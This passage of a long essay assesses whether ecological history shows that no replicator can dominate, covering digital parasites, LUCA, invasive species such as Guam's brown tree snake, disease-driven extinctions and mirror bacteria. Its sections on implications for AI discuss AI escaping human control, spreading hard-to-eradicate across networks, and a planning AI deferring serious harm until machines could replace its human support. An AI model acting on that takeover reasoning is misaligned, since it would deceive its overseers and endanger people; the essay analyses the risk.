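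According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Ray had expected to spend years adjusting the system before anything interesting happened, but complex ecologies appeared the first time it ran without crashing. Parasites had also evolved quickly in Nils Barricelli's computer experiments in the 1950s. But Ray's parasites could evolve only because he had chosen to let programs run one another's code. They also needed copying errors to arise, and AI systems can be copied without errors.

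*Inevitability of the emergence and persistence of genetic parasites* (Koonin, Wolf and Katsnelson, 2017) argues that parasites will arise in any evolving system of replicators. A replicator needs instructions for making the copying machinery and a tag that marks it for copying. If the tag is separate from the instructions, a copy can lose some of the instructions, keep the tag and still multiply. The shorter copy multiplies faster. In the 1960s the biochemist Sol Spiegelman gave viral RNA a steady supply of ready-made copying enzyme, and after 74 transfers the RNA had lost 83 per cent of its length.

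A replicator could protect itself completely only if all of it served as the tag, so that any loss would prevent copying. Koonin and colleagues argue that such a replicator would not last. Thorough checking uses energy and brings no benefit while there are no parasites, so variants that check less would replace the original, and parasites could then return. They add that checking always requires some energy, because erasing one bit of information takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature.

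The account of how parasites arise is more convincing than the claim that nothing can get rid of them. Erasing a bit at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and a cell gets more than 20 times as much from breaking down one molecule of ATP, its main energy carrier. Such a small energy requirement does not show that defence must fail. Koonin and colleagues offer stronger evidence from real genomes: microbes lose defence genes more often than other kinds of gene, which suggests that the practical burden of defence is much higher than the physical minimum. But they note that some bacteria with very small genomes seem to have no genetic parasites.

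Parasites do not persist in every model. In *Evolution of linkage and genome expansion in protocells*, a simulation of genes inside primitive cells, parasites copied themselves 50 per cent faster than useful genes and initially made up a quarter of all molecules. They had virtually disappeared after about 16 generations, because cells with many parasites reproduced poorly. Whether parasites persist therefore depends on how the replicators are grouped. In a well-mixed system, parasites can destroy their hosts and then themselves. In a 2024 review, *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems*, Solé, Kempes and colleagues conjecture that parasites are inevitable, because they are widespread in both natural and digital systems. They note that the conjecture still needs a rigorous formulation.

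### The lineage that filled every niche

All known cells belong to a single lineage, which is the strongest challenge to the premise that no replicator has achieved total dominance. They use nearly the same genetic code and build proteins with the same basic machinery, which is very strong evidence of a shared origin. Biologists call the ancestral population the last universal common ancestor, or LUCA.

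In 2024 Edmund Moody and colleagues estimated that LUCA lived about 4.2 billion years ago, only a few hundred million years after the Earth formed. They used pairs of genes that arose by duplication before LUCA. Both copies passed through all the later splits in the tree of life, so each pair provides two records of those splits. The estimate depends on models of how fast genes change, because the oldest widely accepted fossils are only about 3.5 billion years old. Moody and colleagues also inferred that LUCA had about 2,600 proteins, including some from an immune system against viruses. If so, it already had parasites, and it probably lived among other organisms that have no living descendants.

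The disappearance of those other organisms looks like the result of a takeover, but chance could have produced it. Suppose that each lineage is as likely to split as to die out, and that each of these happens once every 10 million years on average. The chance that a given lineage has any descendants after a time *t*, in millions of years, is

1/(1 + 0.1t)

A single lineage has a 1 in 401 chance of surviving for 4 billion years. If life began with ten unrelated, equally good lineages, the chance that any would survive that long is only 2.5 per cent. If any did, there is a 99 per cent chance that only one would. David Raup and James Valentine reached a similar conclusion in 1983, and added that the survival of our form of life does not imply that it was superior.

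A second form of life might also have survived without anyone noticing. Carol Cleland and Shelley Copley proposed in 2005 that microbes of separate origin could live alongside ordinary ones, an idea now called the "shadow biosphere". Biologists usually look for unknown microbes by searching for genes that all known cells share, which would miss an organism without them. The best-known candidate for unusual chemistry was a bacterium from Mono Lake in California. In 2010 Felisa Wolfe-Simon and colleagues reported that it could build arsenic into its DNA in place of phosphorus. Two other groups failed to confirm this in 2012, and *Science* retracted the paper in 2025 despite the authors' objections. The bacterium belonged to a known family, so even a confirmed result would not have been evidence of a separate origin.

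Nobody has found a shadow biosphere. If one exists, even the lineage of LUCA has not removed all its rivals, and the premise is better supported than it looks. If none exists, one lineage has filled every known niche, but only by becoming many kinds of organism that eat, infect and exclude one another. LUCA's own way of life did not spread across the planet, and no cell of its type could have grown both in a hot spring and as part of an oak.

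The family tree also shows that no lineage has replaced all the others since LUCA, which lived about 4.2 billion years ago if Moody and colleagues are right. After such a complete sweep, all surviving branches would meet at around the date of the sweep, but the deepest split, between bacteria and archaea, goes back to LUCA. Animals and fungi have also coexisted since they separated more than a billion years ago.

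A sweep that spared a few other lineages would be harder to detect. It would leave a few very old branches that all began to divide again at about the same date. Biologists see no such common date across the major groups, which counts against repeated global sweeps in the more recent record. The evidence is weaker for the first two billion years, because bacteria have left few fossils that could date their early splits and ordinary extinction would have removed most of the old branches anyway.

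The claim that no replicator has filled every niche with copies that stayed alike is true of whole organisms but false of some of their parts. Genes are replicators too, and short stretches of the RNA in the cell's protein-making machinery are almost identical in every known organism. These sequences have hardly changed in four billion years. They reached every niche that cells occupy as small parts of cells whose other genes came to differ enormously.

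## How far invasive species spread and what they destroy

No lineage has replaced all the others since LUCA, but for most of that history, organisms spread slowly among neighbours that were evolving too. Over the past few centuries, people have carried thousands of species across oceans and released them into communities that did not evolve alongside them. These invasions come closer than any laboratory experiment to showing what a newcomer can do to such a community.

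### From arrival to harm

An invasion begins when people move a species beyond its natural range, on purpose or by accident. Ecologists then call it an alien species. *Biological invasions*, a 2025 global assessment, defines an alien species as established once it has a self-sustaining population in the wild. To become established, the species needs a positive invasion fitness (growth rate while rare) in at least some of the places it reaches. An established species may spread, and ecologists usually call it invasive only if it also does harm.

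The British ecologist Mark Williamson popularised the "tens rule", a rule of thumb for how many species pass each stage. As *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?* summarises it, a tenth of the organisms imported into Britain established themselves, and a tenth of those became pests. The rule implies that 99 imported species in 100 never become pests. Organisms imported to control weeds were an exception from the start, as 61 per cent established themselves, partly because people released them deliberately and in large numbers.

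Later evidence does not support the rule's figures. *Tens rule* (Jeschke and Pyšek, 2018) combined 102 tests from 65 publications. On average, about 25 per cent of plants and invertebrates passed each step, and about 50 per cent of vertebrates. At those rates, about 6 in 100 plant and invertebrate species and 25 in 100 vertebrate species would pass two steps, compared with 1 in 100 at the rule's 10 per cent per step.

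The ocean kept far more vertebrate species from invading Europe and North America than resident species did. Jeschke and Strayer (2005), in *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America*, found that people had introduced only about 5 per cent of each continent's native vertebrates to the other. About half of these established themselves, and about half of the established species spread, which leaves about 1.25 per cent of the original species. People often picked animals they expected to thrive, so vertebrates chosen at random would probably succeed less often.

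Estimates of the share of established species that become harmful depend on where and when people look. *Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems* (Pfadenhauer and Bradley, 2024) used records of 9,501 established plants and 2,924 invasive ones. In well-sampled places, the harmful share ranged from 7.2 to 33.8 per cent. It averaged 17 per cent for countries and 25 per cent for continents, presumably because a plant that does damage in one country counts as harmful for the whole continent. The share may also rise over time. *Quantifying levels of biological invasion* reports 2,739 invasive species among 26,242 alien plants in Australia, or about 10 per cent, but also cites a prediction that another 5,907 will become weeds, which would raise the share to 33 per cent.

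### The worldwide count

The most thorough count comes from an assessment by IPBES, an intergovernmental body that reviews research on biodiversity. *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species* (Roy, Pauchard and colleagues, 2023) reported more than 37,000 established alien species, with evidence of harm for more than 3,500. Harmful species made up 6 per cent of the alien plants, 11 per cent of the microbes, 14 per cent of the vertebrates and 22 per cent of the invertebrates. Roy and colleagues thought the number of harmful species was probably an underestimate. The total number of alien species has since grown, and *A global dataset of native and alien distributions of alien species* (Gómez-Suárez, Laeseke and Seebens, 2025) recorded where 39,700 of them now live.

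According to Roy and colleagues, invasive species contributed to 60 per cent of recorded global extinctions of animals and plants, and were the only known cause of 16 per cent. Of the extinctions in which they were a major cause, 90 per cent happened on islands. The biologists Kristen Saban and John Wiens found a similar pattern among 912 species that died out in the past 500 years. The University of Arizona's *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows* reports that invasive species on islands caused most of the losses, but habitat destruction is now the greater threat.

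The same invader can do great damage in one place and little in another. The sea walnut, a jellyfish-like animal, ate so much of the plankton in the Black Sea that it helped cause the anchovy population to collapse. Roy and colleagues note that it has not had this effect in the Mediterranean, the Baltic or the North Sea.

### The brown tree snake on Guam

Brown tree snakes reached the Pacific island of Guam by accident shortly after the Second World War. *Inferring the absence of an incipient population during a rapid response* estimates that the population began with ten or fewer snakes, possibly just one pregnant female. Within a few decades their descendants had spread across the island, and they now live in all its habitats, from forest to grassland. According to *Impacts of the Brown Tree Snake*, they eliminated or seriously reduced most of Guam's 25 resident bird species. The Guam flycatcher,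 which lived nowhere else, is extinct.

At first, the snakes were not the obvious cause of the birds' decline. *Extinction of an Island Forest Avifauna by an Introduced Snake* (Savidge, 1987) showed that the birds' ranges had shrunk as the snakes' range grew. Savidge also set out traps baited with birds. Snakes attacked the bait very often where wild birds had declined, and seldom or never where bird numbers were stable.

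A predator that depends on one kind of prey starves if it eats all of it, as *Didinium* did in Gause's tubes. Brown tree snakes on Guam also eat small lizards, which remained plentiful, so the snakes could keep hunting birds after the birds had become too rare to support them. The birds had no experience of a snake that climbs at night and takes birds and eggs from the nest. Guam's only native snake is a small burrower that eats insects.

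The snakes removed the birds but did not fill their niches. *'Natural experiment' Demonstrates Top-Down Control of Spiders by Birds* describes Guam as the only place in the world where insect-eating birds have effectively vanished from a whole landscape, and no introduced species has replaced them in the forests. The trees have also lost birds that spread their seeds. According to *Effects of an invasive predator cascade to plants via mutualism disruption*, about 70 per cent of the 45 or so native tree species in the main type of undisturbed forest rely mainly on birds for this. *Seed dispersal as an ecosystem service* reports that introduced birds have not replaced the lost fruit-eaters.

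Saipan, Tinian and Rota, all within 120 miles of Guam, still have relatively healthy bird populations, partly because people have worked to keep the snakes from spreading. The United States spends several million dollars a year inspecting cargo that leaves Guam, though stowaway snakes have still turned up as far away as Spain. Trapping snakes has also helped on Guam itself, at the air base that sheltered one of the last populations of the Micronesian starling. *Recent recovery and expansion of Guam's locally endangered Sali Micronesian Starling* describes how this native bird has since increased and spread, although the snakes are still there.

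### Introduced plants on oceanic islands

In 2008 the ecologists Dov Sax and Steven Gaines reported that introduced plants, by contrast, had roughly doubled the number of plant species growing wild on oceanic islands. New Zealand had 2,065 native plant species and had gained 2,069 introduced ones, while losing only three natives.

The doubling is not universal. *Drivers of the relative richness of naturalized and invasive plant species* reports a median of 48 introduced species for every 100 native species on islands, compared with 8 on mainlands. Introduced species outnumbered natives on 26 per cent of the islands. Worldwide, *Widespread homogenization of plant communities in the Anthropocene* lists 10,138 plant species established outside their native range and an estimated 1,065 that have gone extinct from all causes.

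Plant diversity can rise on every island while it falls worldwide. Suppose two islands each have 100 plant species found nowhere else. Each loses 5 of them, and both gain the same 50 species from a nearby continent. Each island now has 145 species, but the world has lost 10 and gained none, and the islands have become more alike.

More extinctions may follow, because a tree can live for centuries after its seedlings have stopped surviving, and seeds can lie dormant in the soil. *Alien plant invasions and native plant extinctions* gives further reasons why the link between introduced plants and extinctions is unclear. Researchers lack suitable data, confirming that a species has gone takes a long time, and weed control may have prevented some losses.

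The theory of competition would still predict the contrast with Guam, because a competitor excludes others only within a niche. An island has dry slopes, wet valleys and salty shores, and a plant that wins in one of these places may lose in another. A predator faces no such restriction if it has something else to eat. Island plants also had a long history of competing with other plants, so the kind of competition the newcomers brought was familiar. Roy and colleagues attribute 24 per cent of documented harm to native species to competition, compared with 18 per cent to predation, but a plant that loses most of its range to a competitor can survive in what is left.

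### Enemies left behind

Enemy release could explain why some invaders do so well, and there is good evidence that they leave many enemies behind. In 2003 Charles Mitchell and Alison Power studied 473 European plant species that had become established in the United States and found that, on average, 84 per cent fewer species of fungi infected them there than in Europe.

It is harder to show that this loss is what allows invaders to spread. Some of the best evidence comes from releasing an invader's old enemy where the invader has spread. By the 1920s, prickly pear cactus from the Americas had overrun more than 20 million hectares of Australia. People released a moth whose caterpillars eat the cactus. Within about a decade, the caterpillars had destroyed most of it, and both species have persisted at much lower numbers.

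New enemies do not always have this effect. *Boom-bust dynamics in biological invasions* (Strayer, D'Antonio and colleagues, 2017) describes zebra mussels in the Hudson River, whose death rate rose from 46 per cent a year to more than 99 per cent over the first 20 years of the invasion, partly because native blue crabs ate more of them. Their numbers did not fall, because they produced enough young to make up for the losses.

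A literature review led by Jeschke (2012) found better support for enemy release than for the idea that resident species keep invaders out, though support for both had declined over time. The review also found relatively weak support for the idea that islands are especially easy to invade, although Pfadenhauer and Bradley later found that a larger share of established plants did harm on islands than on mainlands.

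### Resistance from the residents

On Christmas Island in the Indian Ocean, native red crabs alone seem to have kept giant African snails, an introduced species, in check. The snail population exploded after yellow crazy ants, an earlier invader, reduced the number of crabs.

In theory, a community with more species resists invasion better because it leaves less of each resource unused. Experiments in small plots support this. In 2002, Theodore Kennedy and colleagues reported that Minnesota grassland plots with more resident species had fewer and smaller invading plants.

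Comparisons between large regions give less support to the idea that species-rich communities repel invaders. Jeschke and Strayer found no clear difference in success between vertebrates that crossed the Atlantic eastward and those that crossed westward, although North America has the richer and less disturbed wildlife. Pfadenhauer and Bradley found that a larger share of established plants became harmful in the tropics, where native species are most numerous. Tropical communities may still repel more plants before they establish, which that result does not measure. But a large region with many species usually also has many kinds of habitat, which provide room for newcomers as well as natives.

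Even where resident species resist invaders, they rarely keep all of them out. *Resident Parasitoids and Biotic Resistance to Invasive Species in Hawaiʻi* (2026), which examines the role of native and introduced natural enemies in this resistance, reports that about 17 to 20 new species still become established in Hawaii every year.

### Booms that end in a crash

Some invaders multiply rapidly and then decline steeply, but Simberloff and Gibbons (2004), in *Now you See them, Now you don't!*, concluded that such collapses happen only occasionally. The giant African snail and the Canadian pondweed seem to rise and fall this way in many places, but several other famous crashes may have been low points in a repeating cycle. Simberloff and Gibbons also warned that an invader can do lasting ecological damage before it declines.

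Other ecologists think crashes are common, particularly among introduced birds. Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure a crash. Many compare the highest count with the lowest later count. If a population stays at 100 but is miscounted as 130 one year and 70 in a later year, it appears to have fallen by 46 per cent. Strayer and colleagues tested this measure on simulated populations and found that it often indicated crashes that had not happened.

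The causes are also uncertain. Strayer and colleagues reviewed 56 studies of booms and busts, and only 16 had demonstrated a cause. Sometimes the cause is another invader, in which case native species gain little from the crash. In the North American Great Lakes, for example, quagga mussels displaced zebra mussels in many places, and the total number of invasive mussels rose greatly.

### What this record would imply for AI

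None of these invaders has taken over every habitat. The brown tree snake lives throughout Guam but not in the sea around it. If each of 37,000 established species had a 1 in 12,000 chance of total dominance, the chance that at least one would achieve it would be about 95 per cent. Since none has, the true chance for species like these is probably lower, although many of them arrived recently and are still spreading. Like the evidence from the longer history of life, this estimate is based on ordinary organisms and may not apply to an engineered replicator.

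The worst losses are concentrated among species that had never faced the kind of enemy that arrived. Inexperience may not fully explain this, because island species also tend to have small populations and nowhere else to live, and these effects are hard to separate.

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has compared AI to an invasive species. If AI systems that escaped human control followed the pattern of biological invasions, most would die out or do little harm. A few would do severe damage, mainly to institutions that had only faced human attackers.

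AI may cause harm at a higher rate than introduced species do. People deliberately install many AI systems where they expect them to work well, much as they release insects to control weeds, and those insects established themselves far more often than the tens rule predicts. Software can also cross the Atlantic in under a second, while most vertebrates never crossed it. AI could also be difficult to remove. Roy and colleagues report that 88 per cent of attempts to eradicate invasive species on 998 islands succeeded but that most attempts in the sea and other connected waters failed, and a computer network is more like connected water than an island.

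Of the three possible outcomes, invasions most often lead to partial disruption. This is not very reassuring, because partial disruption can still wipe out a species. The brown tree snake exterminated the Guam flycatcher, though it did not fill the flycatcher's niche or take over Saipan, Tinian or Rota. Humans are much safer in one respect, because they live on every continent and no local disaster could reach them all. Living so widely would protect them less against an AI system that could act everywhere at once.

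Invasions provide almost no evidence about whether an AI could gain control. Snakes and weeds cannot plan, so their failure to gain power over other species does not show that a system capable of planning would fail too. On Guam, humans have that kind of power. They brought the snakes to the island and now decide which cargo to search and where to set traps.

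## Whether a disease can wipe out its host

Guam's snakes could live on lizards when birds became rare, but many pathogens have no such alternative. They multiply only inside a host, so they would disappear too if they killed every host. Defenders of the argument from ecology use this dependence to explain why plague is not a counterexample. The standard model of epidemics shows when their reply holds and when it fails.

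### How an epidemic ends by itself

In 1927 William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published a model that divides a population into people who are susceptible, infectious or recovered. Kun, Hubai and colleagues (2023), in *Do pathogens always evolve to be less virulent?*, use a version of it. Let *S* be the share of the population that is susceptible, *I* the share that is infectious, *β* the rate of transmission and *γ* the rate at which infectious people recover. Then

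dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = I(βS − γ)

The second equation has the same form as the one for algae growing on a nutrient, with susceptible people in place of the nutrient. The number of infected people grows while *S* is above *γ*/*β*, and each new case leaves one fewer susceptible person.

The ratio *β*/*γ* is R0, the average number of new infections that one case causes in a population with no immunity. (If the disease also kills people at a rate *δ*, R0 is *β*/(*γ* + *δ*), because death ends the infectious period too.) Once only a share *S* is still susceptible, each case causes R0 × *S* new infections. Spread declines when this number falls below 1, which happens when the immune share exceeds

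1 − 1/R0

This threshold is 50 per cent if R0 is 2 and 67 per cent if R0 is 3.

More people than that catch the disease, because many are infectious when the population reaches the threshold, and they go on infecting others at a declining rate. Let *z* be the share that has caught the disease by the end. Over the whole epidemic, the average person is exposed R0 × *z* times. If exposures fall at random, the chance of escaping all of them is e^(−R0 × z). The share that escapes is also 1 − *z*, so

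1 − z = e^(−R0 × z)

In the model, the disease eventually infects about 80 per cent of people if R0 is 2 and about 94 per cent if R0 is 3. Some people escape infection in both cases, even though nobody has tried to stop the disease.

The model assumes that people mix at random and that recovery brings lasting immunity. Neither assumption holds exactly for real diseases, and immunity is central to the dispute over mirror bacteria because immune systems might fail to recognise them.

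### Why the last hosts usually escape

Suppose that an infected animal passes a disease to three others where 300 animals live on each square kilometre. If its contacts are proportional to the density of animals, it will infect only one other where there are 100 per square kilometre, and fewer than one below that density. The disease then dies out while some hosts are still alive. Even if it killed every animal it infected, a single epidemic would leave about 18 of the 300 animals on each square kilometre, or 6 per cent, and these could breed.

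A pathogen can also die out by chance. *Identifying Reservoirs of Infection* defines the critical community size as the smallest closed population in which a pathogen can persist indefinitely. In smaller populations, the number of cases often falls so low that the last few infected hosts happen to infect nobody. In the 1950s, the statistician Maurice Bartlett found that measles kept disappearing from smaller towns until someone brought it back.

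The simplest models predict that a parasite with one host species and density-dependent transmission will always die out before its host. De Castro and Bolker reviewed the exceptions in *Mechanisms of disease‐induced extinction* (2005). In the field studies they covered, the most commonly cited reasons for extinction were that the host population was already small or that the pathogen had a reservoir, another host in which it could persist.

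Small populations are vulnerable because the share that escapes infection may amount to less than one animal. If 6 per cent escape, that is 60 animals in a population of 1,000, but only 0.6 in a population of 10. Even if a few animals survive, they may fail to find mates. Boldin and Kisdi (2016) note that models with density-dependent transmission do not typically predict extinction, but can if the host reproduces poorly when rare.

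A pathogen need not decline with its host if it has a reservoir. The reservoir can be another species, or a life stage of the same species, that tolerates the infection. *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions* explains that the reservoir keeps producing infectious material while the vulnerable host dwindles.

The protection also fails if contacts do not become rarer as hosts do. Animals look for mates even when few are around. If each infected animal has the same number of partners at 30 animals per square kilometre as at 300, R0 stays at 3 and there is no threshold density below which the disease fades. Tasmanian devils get a contagious cancer that spreads through bites, often during mating. *To Lose Both Would Look Like Carelessness* warned that this cancer might have no threshold and so could exterminate the devils even without a reservoir. Devils still live in Tasmania,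 though in much smaller numbers. According to the same article, no pathogen with only one host species was known to have driven that species to extinction.

It is hard to predict which kind of transmission a disease has. *Pathogens, Social Networks, and the Paradox of Transmission Scaling* describes an experiment on ladybirds with a sexually transmitted mite. The mite spread more at high density because crowded ladybirds mated more often, although it was expected to spread equally well at any density.

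Hosts can also evolve. In the simulations of *Drivers of the likelihood of evolutionary rescue*, extinction was generally more likely if hosts could not adapt and if the pathogen had a reservoir. It was least likely if hosts could recover with immunity.

### The chytrid fungus in amphibians

The worst recorded loss of wildlife to a disease was caused by a pathogen with a reservoir. The chytrid fungus *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* infects the skin of frogs and other amphibians. It probably came from Asia, and people have helped to spread it. Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues (2019), in *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity*, concluded that chytrid disease had contributed to the decline of at least 501 species, or 6.5 per cent of all known amphibians, though a related fungus was responsible in one of them. They listed 90 of these species as confirmed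 or presumed extinct in the wild, and another 124 had lost more than 90 per cent of their numbers. Of 292 surviving species with known trends, 60 showed signs of recovery, mostly small increases in individual populations.

The fungus persists in tadpoles and in species that tolerate it, so it does not decline along with the vulnerable species. Scheele and colleagues found that species with large ranges declined less severely. Part of a large range may be unsuitable for the fungus, which dies if it dries out. But it is easier to confirm that a species has disappeared from a small range, which may explain part of the difference.

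Lambert, Womack and colleagues (2020) challenged the figure of 501. Scheele and colleagues had graded the evidence for each species, from expert opinion alone to good sampling before and after the decline. When Lambert's group tried to recreate the grades from the published data table, more than half changed, and many species dropped to expert opinion alone. For 21 species, the only reference was a survey of expert opinion. Lambert's group did not dispute that the disease had done great harm.

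Scheele and colleagues replied in *Response to Comment* (2020) that the table held only part of their evidence, which also included 454 references and the knowledge of people who had worked on the species. They argued that old records need this kind of interpretation because declines peaked in the 1980s and nobody identified the fungus until 1998. For example, a 1989 study reported that Australia's corroboree frogs had declined during a drought, and later work showed that the fungus was involved.

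That is a good reason to use expert judgement, but outsiders still cannot check the judgements, so the total of 501 is less certain than it looks. The total matters for conservation, but it matters much less for whether disease can exterminate a species, because a handful of well-supported cases among the 90 would show that it can.

The epidemic has also shifted toward temperate regions. *Fungal Panzootic Increasingly Threatens Temperate Amphibian Species* (2026) compared records of the fungus with changes in extinction risk. Near the equator, declines linked to the fungus peaked between 1980 and 2004 and have since weakened. In temperate regions, the fungus was not linked to declines during that period, but it is now. The proposed explanation is that amphibians in cooler places are active for only part of the year, which slowed the spread of the disease.

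### The rats of Christmas Island

The evidence from mammals is much weaker. Christmas Island had two native rat species, which visitors found abundant in 1887. Black rats probably came ashore from a ship in 1899. People soon saw sick native rats crawling along footpaths, and both native species were extinct by about 1908. The parasitologist Herbert Durham suspected that the cause was a trypanosome, a single-celled blood parasite, carried by the black rats' fleas.

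Wyatt, Campos and colleagues (*Historical Mammal Extinction on Christmas Island (Indian Ocean)*, 2008) tested 21 museum specimens for the parasite's DNA and found it in six, including both black rats and native rats. Three native rats collected before the black rats arrived had none. Most black rats survive this infection, so they could have served as a reservoir.

The samples are few, however, and the three early specimens all belonged to one native species while the infected native rats belonged to the other. The two laboratories fully confirmed only three of the six positive results. Finding a parasite in a dying population also does not show that the parasite killed the animals, and black rats can harm other species by eating them or their food. Wyatt and colleagues reply that black rats have lived alongside another rat species for centuries in the Marshall Islands, and that Christmas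 Island's native shrew, which should not catch rat trypanosomes, survived until at least 1985. *Infectious Disease, Endangerment, and Extinction* cautions that a cause of extinction that has operated repeatedly is more plausible than one proposed for a single case. Disease is a likely but unproven explanation for the loss of these rats.

### A common tree that stopped reproducing

Amphibians with small ranges and rats on one island are weak evidence of what disease can do to numerous, widespread hosts. The American chestnut was one such host. It grew from Maine to Georgia, and *Scaling approaches and macroecology provide a foundation for assessing ecological resilience* reports that about one tree in four was a chestnut in places such as the Appalachians.

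Chestnut blight, a fungus from Asia, was documented in New York in 1904. By the 1950s it had killed about 4.2 billion American chestnut stems, according to *Optimizing genomic selection for blight resistance in American chestnut backcross populations*. The fungus does not kill the roots, which send up new shoots, and an estimated 431 million stems are still alive as seedlings and sprouts. These rarely flower and almost never produce viable seed before the blight infects them again.

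Biologists call such a species functionally extinct. The chestnut survives, but no longer as a canopy tree that feeds wildlife and reseeds the forest. The Wildlife Conservation Society's *American Chestnut Trees, Functionally Extinct in the Wild* (2026) still used the term in October 2026, when the Bronx Zoo planted 20 hybrids bred for resistance. Oaks, maples and other trees took over the chestnuts' space, which the fungus could not fill because it cannot grow a trunk or hold a place in the canopy.

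### Myxoma virus and the belief that diseases grow milder

A new disease does not necessarily become harmless in time, though many people expect it to because a pathogen that kills its host loses the place it lives. Kun and colleagues trace this expectation to the bacteriologist Theobald Smith and explain why it is not a general law. Roy Anderson and Robert May pointed out that a pathogen's rate of spread and the harm it does may both depend on how fast it multiplies. If so, selection can favour an intermediate level of harm, and a disease that starts below that level can become more harmful.

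The best-known test began in 1950, when Australia released myxoma virus to control its introduced rabbits. The virus came from a South American relative of the rabbit, in which it causes only mild disease. *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights* (Cooke, Taggart and Patel, 2023) reports that the virus reduced Australia's rabbit numbers by more than 90 per cent.

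At first, events seemed to confirm the belief. The original strain killed an estimated 99.8 per cent of the rabbits it infected, and milder strains soon replaced it because the rabbits they infected lived longer, giving mosquitoes more time to pick up the virus. But even most of these milder strains killed 70 to 95 per cent of infected rabbits, according to *Genomic and phenotypic characterization of myxoma virus from Great Britain*.

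The rabbits also became more resistant. In 1961 the original strain killed 71 per cent of the wild rabbits tested from one district in Victoria. Cooke and colleagues combined 37 such trials and found that resistance rose quickly in the first ten years, levelled off, and rose again in the 1970s. Rabbit numbers partly recovered as resistance rose.

The virus then became more dangerous to rabbits that lacked this resistance. Researchers later gave laboratory rabbits virus samples from the 1950s and the 1990s, and *Next step in the ongoing arms race* (2017) reports that most of the 1990s samples, unlike the earlier ones, caused a highly lethal collapse of the immune system. Wild rabbits' resistance partly hid this change, so anyone who had looked only at their deaths would have missed it.

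Other diseases show no consistent trend in virulence. According to Kun and colleagues, HIV became less virulent in Uganda, stayed about the same in Switzerland and became more virulent in the Netherlands, while smallpox grew deadlier over the centuries. Rabbits survived in Australia largely because some happened to have genes that protected them and passed those genes on. A population without such variation could not have recovered this way.

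### Why uniform populations are vulnerable

The epidemic threshold shows how variety protects a population. Suppose a crop disease has an R0 of 3 when every plant is susceptible. If more than two-thirds of the plants are resistant and they are well mixed with the rest, the disease cannot spread, and even most of the susceptible plants escape. In a uniform crop, either all the plants are resistant or none are, so the crop may escape the disease completely for years and then fail everywhere in one season.

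This happened to maize in the United States in 1970. Breeders had adopted an inherited trait that stopped plants from making pollen, which made hybrid seed cheaper to produce. *Comparative Genome Structure, Secondary Metabolite, and Effector Coding Capacity across Cochliobolus Pathogens* describes how the trait spread through breeding lines in the 1960s until almost all the country's hybrid maize had it. The trait also made the plants susceptible to a previously unknown strain of a leaf fungus. The epidemic of 1970–71 cut the maize yield by 15 per cent and cost more than a billion dollars, according to *Digital decision support integrated with diagnostics and precision fungicide application*. Maize recovered because seed companies returned to lines they still had without the trait.

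### What epidemics would imply for AI

Heard, Smith and colleagues (2013), in *Increased threat of disease as species move towards extinction*, found that disease often causes local declines but rarely causes global extinctions. The clearest extinctions involve hosts with small ranges and pathogens that can persist outside that host. Among widespread hosts, the American chestnut came closest, but it did not die out completely. Humans are numerous, varied and widespread, so the record suggests that a natural disease is unlikely to kill all of them, though it could still kill a great many. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people within a few years.

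A pathogen does not replace its host, so these cases fit the premise that no replicator has achieved total dominance. But the premise would also hold if AI destroyed humanity and other life survived, as the forest survived the loss of its chestnuts.

The defenders' reply about plague would apply to an AI system only while the system depended on people. If it needed humans to run power stations and make chips, it would lose its support by killing them. If machines could do that work, they would serve as a reservoir, and the system could outlast the people it harmed. Unlike a fungus, an AI system capable of planning could notice that it depended on its host, and might avoid doing serious harm until it had found another source of support.

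Some defences that work against disease might also work against AI. A harmful program that spread from computer to computer would decline once people had protected more than 1 − 1/R0 of the vulnerable machines, provided it could not change to evade the protection. Copies of an AI system might also share a weakness, as the maize plants did. But people use the same few operating systems and cloud providers almost everywhere, so a fault in one could expose human institutions in the same way.

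## The dispute over whether mirror bacteria could invade

The chytrid fungus wiped out frogs that had little defence against it, while it survived in other hosts. Some biologists fear that mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules, would have the same two advantages over a far wider range of species. Others calculate that such bacteria would mostly starve and die out. The dispute helps in judging the argument from ecology because it concerns a replicator that only engineers could produce, and both sides analyse it with the same theory of competition.

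### Molecules with a left and a right form

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of gloves. Both forms have the same atoms joined in the same order, but neither can be rotated to match the other. Chemists call this property chirality, or handedness. It matters to living things because they recognise a molecule by how well it fits with their own molecules. Smell receptors are handed too, so one form of carvone smells of spearmint and the other of caraway.

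Life almost always uses only one of the two mirror-image forms of each of its main building blocks. Cells make their proteins from left-handed amino acids, and their DNA and RNA contain right-handed sugars. Bacterial cell walls are one exception, because they contain some right-handed amino acids. Nobody knows how life settled on this arrangement. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, note that the usual forms do not seem inherently better than their mirror images.

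In a mirror bacterium, every molecule that comes in left- and right-handed forms would be the reverse of the one in ordinary bacteria. Grown alone with food of the right form, it should grow as well as its ordinary counterpart. None exists, and according to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), nobody has reported a mirror organism that can reproduce. Ordinary life could not evolve into one, because evolution works in small steps and a cell would have to reverse thousands of interlocking parts at once.

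Mirror bacteria count against the claim, made about grey goo in the 2006 thread, that anything possible would have evolved already. If a mirror bacterium can exist, as the scientists on both sides assume, then four billion years of natural selection could not reach it from existing life, so its absence is not evidence about how well it would do.

### The 2024 warning

In the December 2024 *Science* paper *Confronting risks of mirror life*, 38 scientists concluded that nobody should make mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). Some of the scientists had long hoped to create mirror bacteria, and most of the group had at first doubted that the risk was serious.

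Adamala and colleagues weigh an ecological disadvantage of mirror bacteria against an advantage. The disadvantage is that many of the molecules bacteria eat are handed, and a mirror bacterium would use the common forms poorly or not at all. It would have to rely heavily on nutrients without handedness, so it would probably grow more slowly than its neighbours. Adamala and colleagues still think many natural environments contain enough of these nutrients to support it.

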